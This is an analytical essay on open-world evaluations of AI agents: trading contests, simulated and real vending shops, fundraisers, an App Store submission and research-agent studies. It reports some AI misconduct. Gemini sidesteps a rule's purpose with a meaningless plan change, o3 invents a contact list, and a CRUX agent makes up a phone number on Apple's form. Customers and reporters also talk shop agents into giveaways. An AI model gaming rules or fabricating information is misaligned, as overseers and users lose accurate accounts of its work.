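However, agents don't always follow the purpose of a rule. In one of Nof1's trial runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash was allowed to choose "hold" at most three times in a row. It complained about the limit in its reasoning, made a meaningless change to its trading plan, and then went back to holding. An evaluator who checked only for broken rules would have missed this.

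Models' trading habits also seem fairly stable. Nof1 reports that, across its trial runs, Qwen consistently made the largest bets and stated the highest confidence, while Claude rarely bet on prices falling. But the models were very sensitive to small changes in the prompt, so a habit measured with one prompt may disappear with another. Several misread the market when the data ran from newest to oldest, even though the prompt explained the order.

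### The case for live contests

Live contests have an advantage over backtests, which replay past markets, because results that don't exist yet can't leak into the test. Leaks in backtests can be hard to spot. Wang tested a rule that buys a stock for a day after good company news and bets against it after bad news. Matching headlines to prices by date made the rule appear to earn 0.32% per trade, but many of those headlines had come out in the evening, after the market close at which the rule supposedly traded. With the correct publication times, and trades at the next morning's price, the rule lost 0.07% per trade.

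Live trading also shows the actual cost of each trade, which a backtest has to assume. Xue (2026), in *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings*, ran 12 trading strategies on the same simulated prices, first with immediate trades at the closing price and then with delays and extra costs. The two rankings by Sharpe ratio had a correlation of 0.82 in a calm market and 0.21 in a volatile market with only two assets. Both estimates are very uncertain because each run had only 12 trading steps, but an assumption that few readers would notice can apparently change which strategy ranks first.

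Supporters also argue that live trading tests something that fixed questions don't. Yu, Li and You (2025) say in *LiveTradeBench* that most benchmarks test isolated reasoning, not decisions under uncertainty. Nof1 makes a similar case for using real money, since its models had to deal with real fees and opponents. The exchange it used also lets outsiders verify that each trade took place. These are good reasons to think a live contest is realistic, but the record still covers only 17 days.

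Organisers could make live contests more informative by running several copies of each model at once, which would let them measure model randomness immediately. They could also publish each agent's exposures and compare its choices with random ones, as Wang did with past data. Sina reports that Nof1 plans longer contests and comparisons with simple strategies such as buying and holding, though its second season had not begun by late November 2026. Even with these changes, luck from world events will take years to average out.

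Results from public contests may also understate what AI can earn. Jim Moran, who writes Flat Circle, expects the same agents to do better inside a good hedge fund, which has private research and trades faster. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, wrote that no AI trading bot he follows has shown a lasting advantage, but that people who find a profitable strategy will keep it secret. Poor public results are therefore good evidence about general-purpose agents that trade on public information, but much weaker evidence about what private firms can do with the same models.

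## Running a vending business, simulated and real

Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, has AI agents run small shops both in a simulator and in the real world. Researchers can restart a simulated shop from the same position as many times as their budget allows. A real shop has real customers, but researchers can't rerun its year to see how much luck affected the result.

### Five runs with a simulated machine

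*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave an agent $500 and a simulated vending machine with 12 slots. The agent had to find wholesalers, order goods by email, tell a helper program to stock the machine, set prices, collect the cash and pay a fee of $2 a day. Each step was easy, but a run could last 2,000 messages and cover several months of simulated time. The score was the agent's cash plus its unsold stock at wholesale prices.

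For each product, GPT-4o chose a normal price, normal daily sales, and a price elasticity, which measures how much sales fall as the price rises. If a drink normally sells ten cans a day and has an elasticity of −1.5, raising its price by 20% cuts sales by 30%, to seven cans. The simulator then adjusted sales for the weekday, month, weather and variety of products, and added random noise.

Each model had five runs. One person, who knew nothing about the task beforehand, did it once for five hours.

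| Operator | Average net worth | Worst run | Fewest items sold in a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 0 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 0 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 108 |

Sonnet's average is misleading because its five runs ended very differently. Only three finished with more than the starting $500. The other two must have ended between $476 and $500, so the three good runs averaged about $3,375. An evaluator who ran Sonnet once could have concluded that it was much better than the person, or that it couldn't run a vending machine at all.

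The comparison with the person is weak for other reasons too. The human run covered 67 simulated days, while Sonnet's runs averaged about 124, so Sonnet had more time to make money. Backlund and Petersson expect people to be more consistent than models, but their evidence is mainly that the participant thought bankruptcy was very unlikely.

### Where the spread came from

In Sonnet's worst run, the machine was empty, so poor demand can't explain the result. The agent had ordered goods and received an email with the expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, it told its helper to stock the machine, but the goods had not arrived, and the helper reported an error. Waiting until later in the day would have solved the problem. Instead, the agent declared the business closed, and when the $2 fee kept coming out of its account, it tried to report a crime to the FBI.

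o3-mini's worst run began with the same mistake about a delivery. Later the agent started typing out the names of its tools instead of using them, and it did nothing useful for about 1,300 messages. Gemini 1.5 Flash failed within a few days in four of its five runs, without selling anything. Other runs went wrong because the agent forgot its orders or got stuck in a loop.

Much of the variance therefore came from the agents and is evidence about their ability. A trader's returns can vary from year to year because markets do, whatever the trader's skill. But an agent that manages a shop well in three runs and abandons it in two, over something like a late delivery, is unreliable. More runs would give a more precise estimate of its failure rate but would not lower it. Five runs give only a very rough estimate, since the Wilson interval for two failures in five runs extends from 12% to 77%.

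Some of the spread may have come from the simulator's random noise, or from the supplier emails, which GPT-4o wrote. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) removes most of this randomness. It had 18 models each run a simulated online shop five times, for a year each time. Fixed rules decide what customers buy and which prices suppliers accept, and a language model only puts the suppliers' decisions into words. Four models still went bankrupt in some of their runs but not in others. Two of GPT-5.5's runs ended in bankruptcy as early as day 17, before the agent had received any money from sales.

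### Vending-Bench 2

The newer version, which Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes, lasts a full year and counts only the money in the bank at the end. It is also less predictable. Suppliers may try to cheat the agent or go out of business, deliveries may be late, and customers may demand refunds. In return, agents have better tools for notes and reminders. These were the top five models in September 2026, each averaged over five runs:

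| Model | Final balance |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 ± $1,074 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 ± $2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 ± $1,181 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 ± $1,338 |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 ± $1,604 |

The order of the two Claude models could easily be luck. The strength of the evidence for Astra's lead depends on what the ± figures mean. If they are standard deviations of single runs, Astra leads Opus 5 by about four standard errors, which is strong evidence. If they are standard errors, it leads by only 1.8 standard errors.

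On either reading, the best agents have become much more consistent. In the original test, the standard deviation of Sonnet's results was at least 64% of their average. Astra's is between 7% and 15%, although the simulated world now contains more bad luck. This supports the view that most of the original spread came from the agents, though the better tools probably also helped make results more consistent.

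According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, four times Astra's balance. Andon Labs calculated this figure for a good strategy, so it isn't an estimate of what a typical person would earn.

### A fridge in Anthropic's office

In early 2025 Andon Labs and Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that the agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran it for about a month and lost money. Andon Labs staff stocked the shelves and, without telling the agent, also acted as the wholesaler.

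The customers were Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to make the agent misbehave. They persuaded it to give them discount codes and free items, including a tungsten cube. One employee had asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, which led others to want them too. The shop's steepest loss came when the agent bought a large batch of metal cubes and sold them for less than it paid.

Ordinary customers might never have asked for tungsten, so the size of that loss is a poor guide to losses at other shops. But an agent running any shop could set a price without checking the cost. The agent also made mistakes without being tricked. It ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, and it charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge that held the same drink for free.

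*Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic's follow-up report, describes a second phase in which the shop did much better. Weeks with a loss became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London. But Anthropic had changed many things at once. It switched the agent to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, showed it what each item had cost, and made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic also added an AI "chief executive" and a separate agent for branded merchandise.

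Anthropic thinks the checking procedures helped most and the chief executive may have done harm. After Anthropic added it, discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled. Anthropic's judgments are reasonable given the logs, but there was only one business and the changes overlapped, so the results can't show how much of the profit came from the newer models.

People also affected the result. Employees had begun to get tired of pushing for discounts, which would have raised profits even if the agent had stayed the same. Andon Labs bought a laser engraver, which made it easier to sell tungsten cubes at a profit. When the agents were about to agree to buy onions at a fixed future price, an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

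Anthropic then let reporters at the Wall Street Journal test both the old and new set-ups in their newsroom. Futurism reports that the agent started with $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) adds that the business went bankrupt after the reporters manipulated the agent into giving away all its stock.

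The reporters in the newsroom were looking for weaknesses and could build on whatever worked, whereas world luck doesn't adapt to the agent. The newsroom's losses therefore can't be used to estimate what would happen with ordinary customers. A deliberate attack can show that a weakness exists, but measuring how often it would cost money requires a test with ordinary customers.

### A store managed by Luna

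In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco that sells things like candles, books and snacks. A Claude-based agent called Luna manages it. Luna received $100,000, chose the goods, and interviewed and hired human staff. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the rent is $7,500 a month and that the founders aim more to learn what agents can do than to earn retail profits.

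After about five months, a little over $60,000 of the budget was left. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports revenue of about $20,000 and a similar cost for running the AI. Five months' rent comes to $37,500, so the shop would have lost money even if its stock, staff and AI had all been free. The fall in the budget is a less reliable measure of the loss, because Andon Labs was presumably paying some costs separately. If the budget had covered both rent and AI, those costs minus revenue would account for nearly the whole fall, leaving almost nothing for goods and wages.

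Some of the problems were clearly Luna's fault. It charged $48 for a book that normally costs $25. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) reports that Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise. Luna also mismanaged the work schedule so badly that the shop closed for three days.

Other influences on sales had little to do with management. *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (Axios, 2026) reports that some customers had come because they had heard about the experiment. That novelty could raise sales above what the shop would earn under an unknown human manager. But the store's lead employee told Axios that the staff were "not pushing sales", which could lower sales. We can't tell which effect is larger.

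Andon Labs' staff also took part in some decisions. Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that Luna had lost track of its own attendance policy. The lab prompted Luna to look for the policy and consider whether the worker was a good fit, then reviewed its recommendation and carried it out. The shop is therefore poor evidence of how Luna would manage staff alone.

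The lab also replayed the dismissal scenario with seven models. Replaying a single event is a useful way to learn from it, because every model gets the same situation and an evaluator can repeat the test. The replay tests only one decision, but the situation comes from a real workplace.

### Did the simulator predict the real results?

Nobody can yet say whether the simulator ranks models correctly for real shops, because all the real shops described above used Claude models and there is no real-world ranking to compare with the simulator's. Newer models have done better both in the simulator and in Anthropic's office, but part of the improvement in the office may have come from better tools and from people growing tired of pranking the shop.

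The simulator missed important problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the human baseline in Vending-Bench on average, but its successor lost money running a real fridge. The original simulation had no customers who could argue for a discount, no free drinks nearby and no employees with rights. Andon Labs says its real machines inspired the dishonest suppliers, delays and refunds in Vending-Bench 2. This is a good use of an open-world evaluation, because even one shop can reveal a problem that a simulator should include.

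A profit figure from one shop is harder to use. If Luna's store eventually makes money, the cause might be the agent, the neighbourhood, the publicity or the staff. It might also be a newer model, since the founders said in KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* that they would keep switching to the best model available. A similar shop with a human manager and the same budget would help, but the two shops' profits could still differ by luck.

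Vending machines offer a cheaper comparison. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says the company had seven of them in the offices of AI and related companies. Andon Labs could put two models in charge of different machines and swap them every month. A busy office would then help both models equally, and each month would provide new evidence. Customers might still learn tricks that work on one model and try them on the next, so the order of the swaps should be random.

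### Forty-eight years of online trading

*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) keeps some of the realism of a business while allowing repetition. It simulates an online shop using a year of demand records for 98,843 real products from the Chinese wholesale site 1688. The simulator turns each product's recorded demand into an hourly rate of orders, adjusts it for the agent's price and the shop's rating, and draws the actual orders at random. Some problems, such as refunds and bad reviews, appear only later, so the agent has to trace them back to earlier choices.

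Eight models each ran the shop three times in each of two harnesses, a simple one called ReAct and a fuller one called Hermes, for a total of 48 simulated years. Three people with no experience of online selling each ran it for one simulated year, which took them five days. A simple program that followed fixed rules also ran it three times. Every run started with 3,000 yuan, including a deposit.

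| Operator | Average final assets (yuan) | Standard deviation between runs, as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Three people | 217,610 | – |
| Qwen3.7-Max in Hermes | 59,460 | 55.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Hermes | 35,560 | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in ReAct | 40,890 | 3.3% |
| Fixed rules | 24,480 | – |

Qwen had the highest average of any model, but that average is very uncertain. Its three runs varied so much that the standard error is about 18,900 yuan, almost three times Qwen's lead of 6,500 yuan over GPT-5.6 Sol in the same harness. Someone choosing a manager for a real shop might prefer Sol in ReAct, which earned less but did so consistently.

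The market was the same for every model, so its randomness can't easily explain why Qwen's results varied so much more than Sol's. An agent's own behavior can cause such variation. According to the logs, Qwen recorded the wrong end date in one run and stopped filling empty places in its shop with 83 days left. In another run, Kimi K2.6 decided on day 104 that its shop could not recover, and it took no action in 355 of its 523 remaining chances to act.

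The fixed rules provide a baseline for judging the agents, which Luna's store lacks. In six of the 16 combinations of model and harness, the shop grew but the agent earned less on average than the rules did, so the growth is poor evidence of business skill. The people earned almost four times as much as the best combination. Three people are a small sample, but they were beginners, so skilled sellers might have done better.

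All 48 runs used demand from the same 12 months, June 2025 to May 2026, so they have the same weakness as KellyBench's single football season. Shi and colleagues could fix this by loading another year of records, which is much faster than waiting for a real shop to trade for another year. The simulated customers also can't bargain, so a model could do well in MerchantBench and still let real customers talk it into giving away products such as tungsten cubes.

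## One-off projects in the real world: a charity fundraiser and an app launch

Many real projects give an evaluator only one result, such as the amount a campaign raises or a reviewer's decision to approve or reject an app. Andon Labs, by contrast, could put a different model in charge of a vending machine and compare the next month's sales.

### Two fundraisers, a year apart

In April 2025 AI Digest started the AI Village, where several agents pursue a goal together while the public watches online. Each agent has its own computer and internet access, and they share a group chat. Their first goal was to choose a charity and raise as much money for it as they could. Tekofsky reports in *Season 1 Recap* that four agents ran for about two hours a day over 30 days. They raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium.

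A year later, AI Digest set a similar goal for much more capable models, which ran for about as many hours. According to AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase*, the models raised $510 for Doctors Without Borders from 17 donors. That was about a quarter of the previous year's total, so the amount raised is not a reliable measure of ability.

In *More capable AI, less money raised*, Tekofsky (2026) attributes the drop in donations mainly to a less enthusiastic audience, since most of the 2025 donations came from people who were following the agents. Viewers could talk to the agents in a chat in 2025, but AI Digest later closed the chat to humans to see what the agents could do alone. An AI-run fundraiser was also less novel in 2026, because many people were using agents at work.

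The agents made things worse by promoting the campaign mostly to other AIs, on the social networks for agents where they had spent the previous week. One of these sites had 37 writers, but Claude Opus had written 187,270 of its 187,460 comments.

The closed chat and the lost novelty don't reflect the agents' ability, but advertising to readers who were very unlikely to donate was their own bad decision. The total combines all three effects. The agents also mistakenly believed for weeks that the 2025 campaign had raised only $232, and they had already reached $300 when one of the organisers corrected them. The low target may have made them less ambitious and reduced the total, but we can't tell from one campaign.

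Human help also differed between the years. In 2025, according to AI Digest, people repeatedly stepped in when agents typed an email's subject into the address field, but they also distracted the agents with requests to play Wordle. In 2026, one very engaged supporter told GPT-5.4 that it could open a YouTube channel, reported faulty links and suggested that the agents build a game.

Tekofsky rejects the idea that the older models were better fundraisers and points to the websites, promotional video and quiz that the newer ones made. These are good evidence that agents had become better at producing things, but weaker evidence of fundraising skill, since a 29-page campaign site attracted 17 donors. She calls the Village a field experiment, closer to anthropology than to laboratory work. Nobody can neatly repeat it, partly because a later fundraiser would not be the first one run by AI agents.

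Even within one year, the Village has fewer independent results than it has agents. Tekofsky explains in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that each model has only one copy there, with one memory. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, recorded several interface errors in its memory and assumed its next misclick was a bug too. A fresh copy might not have done so. Agents also mislead one another. When o3 invented a list of 93 contacts, the other agents believed it, and the mistake wasted more than eight hours.

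AI Digest was able to repeat some of the other goals. In a contest to play as many games as possible, agents used a shared chat to tell each other which games they were beating, and others copied them. When AI Digest reran the contest without the chat, agents kept playing the first game they found. This is reasonable evidence that the chat caused the copying. A similar rerun of the fundraiser would need new donors who had not heard of the first one.

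### How much of popularity is luck?

If donors acted independently, luck in who happened to donate probably doesn't explain the gap between the two years. The 17 gifts in 2026 averaged $30. The number of donors in such a campaign would typically vary by about four (√17), so the total would vary by about $120 if every gift were $30. Matching the 2025 total would have taken about 66 donors at $30 each. A few very large gifts could have produced the gap, however.

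However, donors may not act independently. People often choose what others have already chosen, so a small early lead can grow. In 2006, Salganik, Dodds and Watts described a way to measure this kind of luck in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They set up a website, Music Lab, where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked.

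The website assigned each visitor at random to one of two conditions. In the independent condition, visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. In the social condition, they also saw how many times earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers divided the social condition into eight separate "worlds", and visitors saw only the downloads from their own world. Every song started with zero downloads in each world, so it had eight chances to become a hit.

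To measure how unpredictable a song's success was, they compared its share of all downloads in every pair of worlds and averaged the differences:

$$u_i = \frac{1}{\binom{W}{2}}\sum_{j<k} |m_{i,j} - m_{i,k}|$$

*W* is the number of worlds and *m*<sub>*i,j*</sub> is song *i*'s share of downloads in world *j*. If a song got 10%, 4% and 1% of downloads in three worlds, the differences would be 6, 9 and 3 points, and its unpredictability would be their average, 6 points. A song's share would differ somewhat between worlds even if listeners didn't influence each other. The researchers therefore split the independent listeners into two random groups 1,000 times and measured the average difference between those groups.

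Success was less predictable when people could see earlier downloads, and even less predictable in a second experiment that listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them across a grid. Popular songs also took a larger share of downloads. Quality still mattered, since the songs that independent listeners liked best rarely did badly and the ones they liked least rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, reports that when researchers inverted the popularity shown to participants, the false popularity of most songs became real over time.

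A fundraiser could work similarly, because an early donation or a popular post can attract more donors. If so, more donors in one campaign won't average out the luck, for the same reason that a hundred runs in one stretch of a market don't. An evaluator would need several campaigns with separate audiences. Music Lab needed more than 14,000 people for the results in its worlds to stabilize, and the 2026 fundraiser had 17 donors. Salganik and colleagues also expected social influence to be much stronger in real markets, which have advertising and media attention, than on their website.

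A cheaper test would randomly assign each visitor to one of two donation pages, each made by a different agent, with the running totals hidden. This would show which page was more persuasive. But it wouldn't test how well the agents attract visitors, which was the main problem in 2026.

### An agent publishes an iPhone app

CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations) is a project to run open-world evaluations regularly. In the first, published in April 2026, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to make a simple app and get it into Apple's App Store. They were more interested in the bureaucracy than the programming. The agent had to set up security certificates, publish a privacy policy, complete Apple's forms and respond to any objections from Apple's reviewers.

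The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in a general-purpose harness called OpenClaw. It had a virtual Mac and accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail. In about 45 minutes it built an app for breathing exercises, did the paperwork and submitted the app. Apple approved it ten days later.

The run cost about $1,000, but development and submission cost only $25. Nearly all the rest went on checking whether Apple had replied, because the researchers had set the agent to wake up every five minutes. During the wait, the agent began delegating the checks to subagents and keeping shorter notes without being asked, which cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3. At the original rate, ten days of checking would have cost $8,400. The total therefore mainly reflects Apple's queue and the researchers' settings, and is a poor guide to the cost of making an app.

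People intervened five times. Kapoor and colleagues classify four of these as unavoidable. For example, Apple prevents software from approving certain security prompts, and the harness crashed once and had to be restarted. The avoidable intervention came when the agent couldn't find login details the researchers had already given it. After asking for help, it found another stored key and continued with that.

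When Apple's form required a phone number, the agent also made one up, using a number reserved for fiction. The researchers noticed the error only later, in the logs. They had told the agent that they would count unnecessary requests for help, and they suspect this encouraged it to invent a number instead of asking.

Apple approved the app despite the false number, a sound switch that did nothing and a screenshot with obvious formatting errors. Another reviewer might have rejected it. Since Apple raised no objections, the run also didn't test whether the agent could deal with a rejection.

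### What one result can rule out

The calculation for an agent that has never succeeded can be turned round for one that has never failed. After *n* successes in a row, the lowest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with the results is

$$p_{\min} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

After one success in one attempt, the lower limit is 5%. CRUX's result is therefore compatible with an agent that nearly always succeeds and with one that usually fails. One failure would have been just as uninformative, because it would have ruled out only success rates above 95%. The limits narrow slowly as attempts accumulate:

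| Number of attempts | Lowest plausible rate if all succeed | Highest plausible rate if all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 2 | 22% | 78% |
| 5 | 55% | 45% |
| 15 | 82% | 18% |
| 59 | 95% | 5% |

One result can still help settle a large disagreement. Suppose one person thinks the agent succeeds 90% of the time and another thinks 10%. A success is nine times as likely if the first person is right, so somebody who found the two views equally plausible beforehand should now give the first a 90% chance of being true. But if the two estimates are 90% and 60%, a success is only one and a half times as likely under the higher one and should change few minds.

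These calculations assume that the evaluators would also have published a failure. If 20 teams each attempted a task with a 5% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 64% of the time. Someone who heard only about the successes could easily think the agents were capable of the task.

Running each agent once is also a very poor way to compare two agents. If one agent succeeds 80% of the time and another 50%, one attempt each will produce the same result half the time. The better agent will come out ahead 40% of the time, and the worse one 10%.

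Kapoor and colleagues could have learned much more about their agent by repeating the steps before submission many times. Submitting dozens of test apps would have burdened Apple's reviewers, so the researchers stopped their practice runs before that point. If each such run costs about $25, 59 runs would cost about $1,500. They would show how often the agent loses its login details or builds a faulty app, but not how often Apple approves the app.

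### The defence of open-world evaluations

Kapoor and colleagues argue that evaluators need large samples only to measure average performance, whereas they want to know the best that agents can do with a large budget and some help. An agent may fail a task in an automated benchmark because it gets stuck on a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block bots. In an open-world evaluation, a person can solve the CAPTCHA and let the agent continue with the task being tested. Abilities that agents show only in favourable conditions today may soon become common, so finding them early gives companies and governments time to prepare.

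The App Store result is a good example of an early warning because even a low success rate would be dangerous. If Apple accepted only 5% of an agent's apps, a spammer who submitted 1,000 would still get 50 into the store. At $25 per attempt, each accepted app would cost about $500. Apple might notice the pattern and block the spammer. The researchers told Apple about the result four weeks before publishing it.

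The argument about the limits of ability is weaker. A success shows that agents can do at least this much, but not how much more. A failure doesn't establish a limit either, because a better harness or a larger budget might have led to success. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that a success in good conditions is little evidence of how a typical attempt would go. They recommend also reporting, where possible, the success rate for a given budget, or pass@k for a large number of attempts.

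Without the logs, nobody would have known about the invented phone number or how the agent cut its own costs, because a simple pass or fail would leave these out. But the log of a long run can contain hundreds of millions of tokens, and the researchers concede that no reading of it is sure to find everything important. The absence of a reported problem is therefore weaker evidence than a problem recorded in the log, which certainly happened.

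### When success depends on a judge

Apple's reviewers check apps against published rules. Research is harder to judge, and experts often disagree about its quality. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about controlling the personality traits of language models, and the other was about detecting when a change in the data will make a model less accurate.

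For each question, agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus computing power for experiments, to write a paper good enough for the conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed both results and rejected them, with scores of 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had done all the engineering and run hundreds of experiments, but they dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small, weak tests, and left more than half of their model budget unspent.

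Kirgis and colleagues chose these judges because ordinary conference review involves a lot of luck. NeurIPS has twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated. A company could also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the acceptances. The original authors had worked on the same questions for months, and the agents couldn't look up the authors' findings, which were not yet online.

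This choice reduces luck but may introduce bias. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, had their own preferred approaches to the questions, and are coauthors of the study. Some of the study's leaders also disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. More reviews by the same people wouldn't remove a bias they share. A better check would be to give outside experts a mix of papers by agents and by people who had the same six days, without saying which was which.

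Even so, the rejections are credible. The scores were very low, and the reviewers gave reasons that other experts can assess. One criticism was that an agent tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no such signal could exist. An AI reviewer that the agents used to check their drafts raised many of the same criticisms and never recommended acceptance. This is weaker support, since the AI reviewer might have rejected good papers too. When the researchers repeated one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness, they saw most of the same failures.

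If we count only passes and fails, two rejections are compatible with a success rate as high as 78%. The scores and the similar mistakes are stronger evidence that these agents did poor research on these two questions. The results don't extend to all research, since AI has succeeded in mathematics, where experts or software can check a proof.

Twelve collaborators made predictions before they saw any results. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. If each of the two papers had that chance and the outcomes were independent, both would fail 49% of the time, so the rejections hardly test the forecast. The predictions were more useful for showing which results were surprising. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about technical errors expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors, but the agents solved all but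 one of their technical problems.

### Making a single run more informative

Kapoor and colleagues recommend that evaluators say in advance what a test is meant to measure, do practice runs, record every human intervention and publish the logs. They also recommend reporting costs and monitoring agents while they work.

Stating what a project is meant to test takes little effort and prevents a lot of confusion. When Anthropic's agents wrote a C compiler for about $20,000, admirers saw months of expert work done in days, while critics pointed out that it couldn't compile a standard beginner's program without extra setup. The result was good evidence that agents can work productively for a long time, but poor evidence that they can produce finished software. Readers argued partly because the project had not made clear which of these it was testing.

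*Into the Unknown* (2026) applies this idea to research. It consists of 15 open problems, each proposed by an earlier paper's author, who also sets the conditions for a successful follow-up. Judges can't change these conditions after seeing an agent's work, but an unexpected and valuable approach may score badly, as with KellyBench's rubric. Having 15 problems also helps, because an agent that failed all of them would probably have an average success rate below about 18% on similar problems.

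Practice runs make an agent less likely to fail because of a fault in the set-up. CRUX's two practice runs revealed several such faults. But if the agent then succeeds, it does so with a set-up that people have already debugged, and a new user may get worse results. Evaluators should therefore report how many practice runs they did and what they changed, as both CRUX studies do.

A record of interventions lets readers judge for themselves. A reader who thinks a harness crash should count against the agent can count two avoidable interventions in the App Store run instead of one. How to interpret help also depends on whether the agent succeeded. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents an extra 24 hours and asked them to make their papers easier to read. The papers still failed, and this help makes the failure more convincing, though it would have made a success less impressive.

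Published logs let other people check what happened, but not whether it would happen again. The logs also can't always be complete. Kirgis and colleagues withheld the detailed log for one of their questions because the original paper was still unpublished. Reading the logs takes a lot of judgment too, and the coauthors disagreed about whether the agents had lacked creativity or become stuck on their first ideas.

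In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) present software that uses AI models to label what an agent was doing at each point in a run. They tried it on a log from one of the CRUX research evaluations, in which the agent and its 79 subagents produced about 13 million tokens. The labels showed much technical work and writing but little sustained effort to develop new hypotheses. This fits the reviewers' criticisms, but it isn't a fully independent check because several people worked on both studies.

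The software has its own sources of error. Analysts choose which model labels the passages, how long the passages are and which categories it uses, and different choices may lead to different findings. Even if several models agree on a label, they may all be wrong. Pilditch and colleagues also warn that better analysis of logs can't make up for having too few runs. Even with a perfect account of how one agent published one app, we wouldn't know how often it could do so again.
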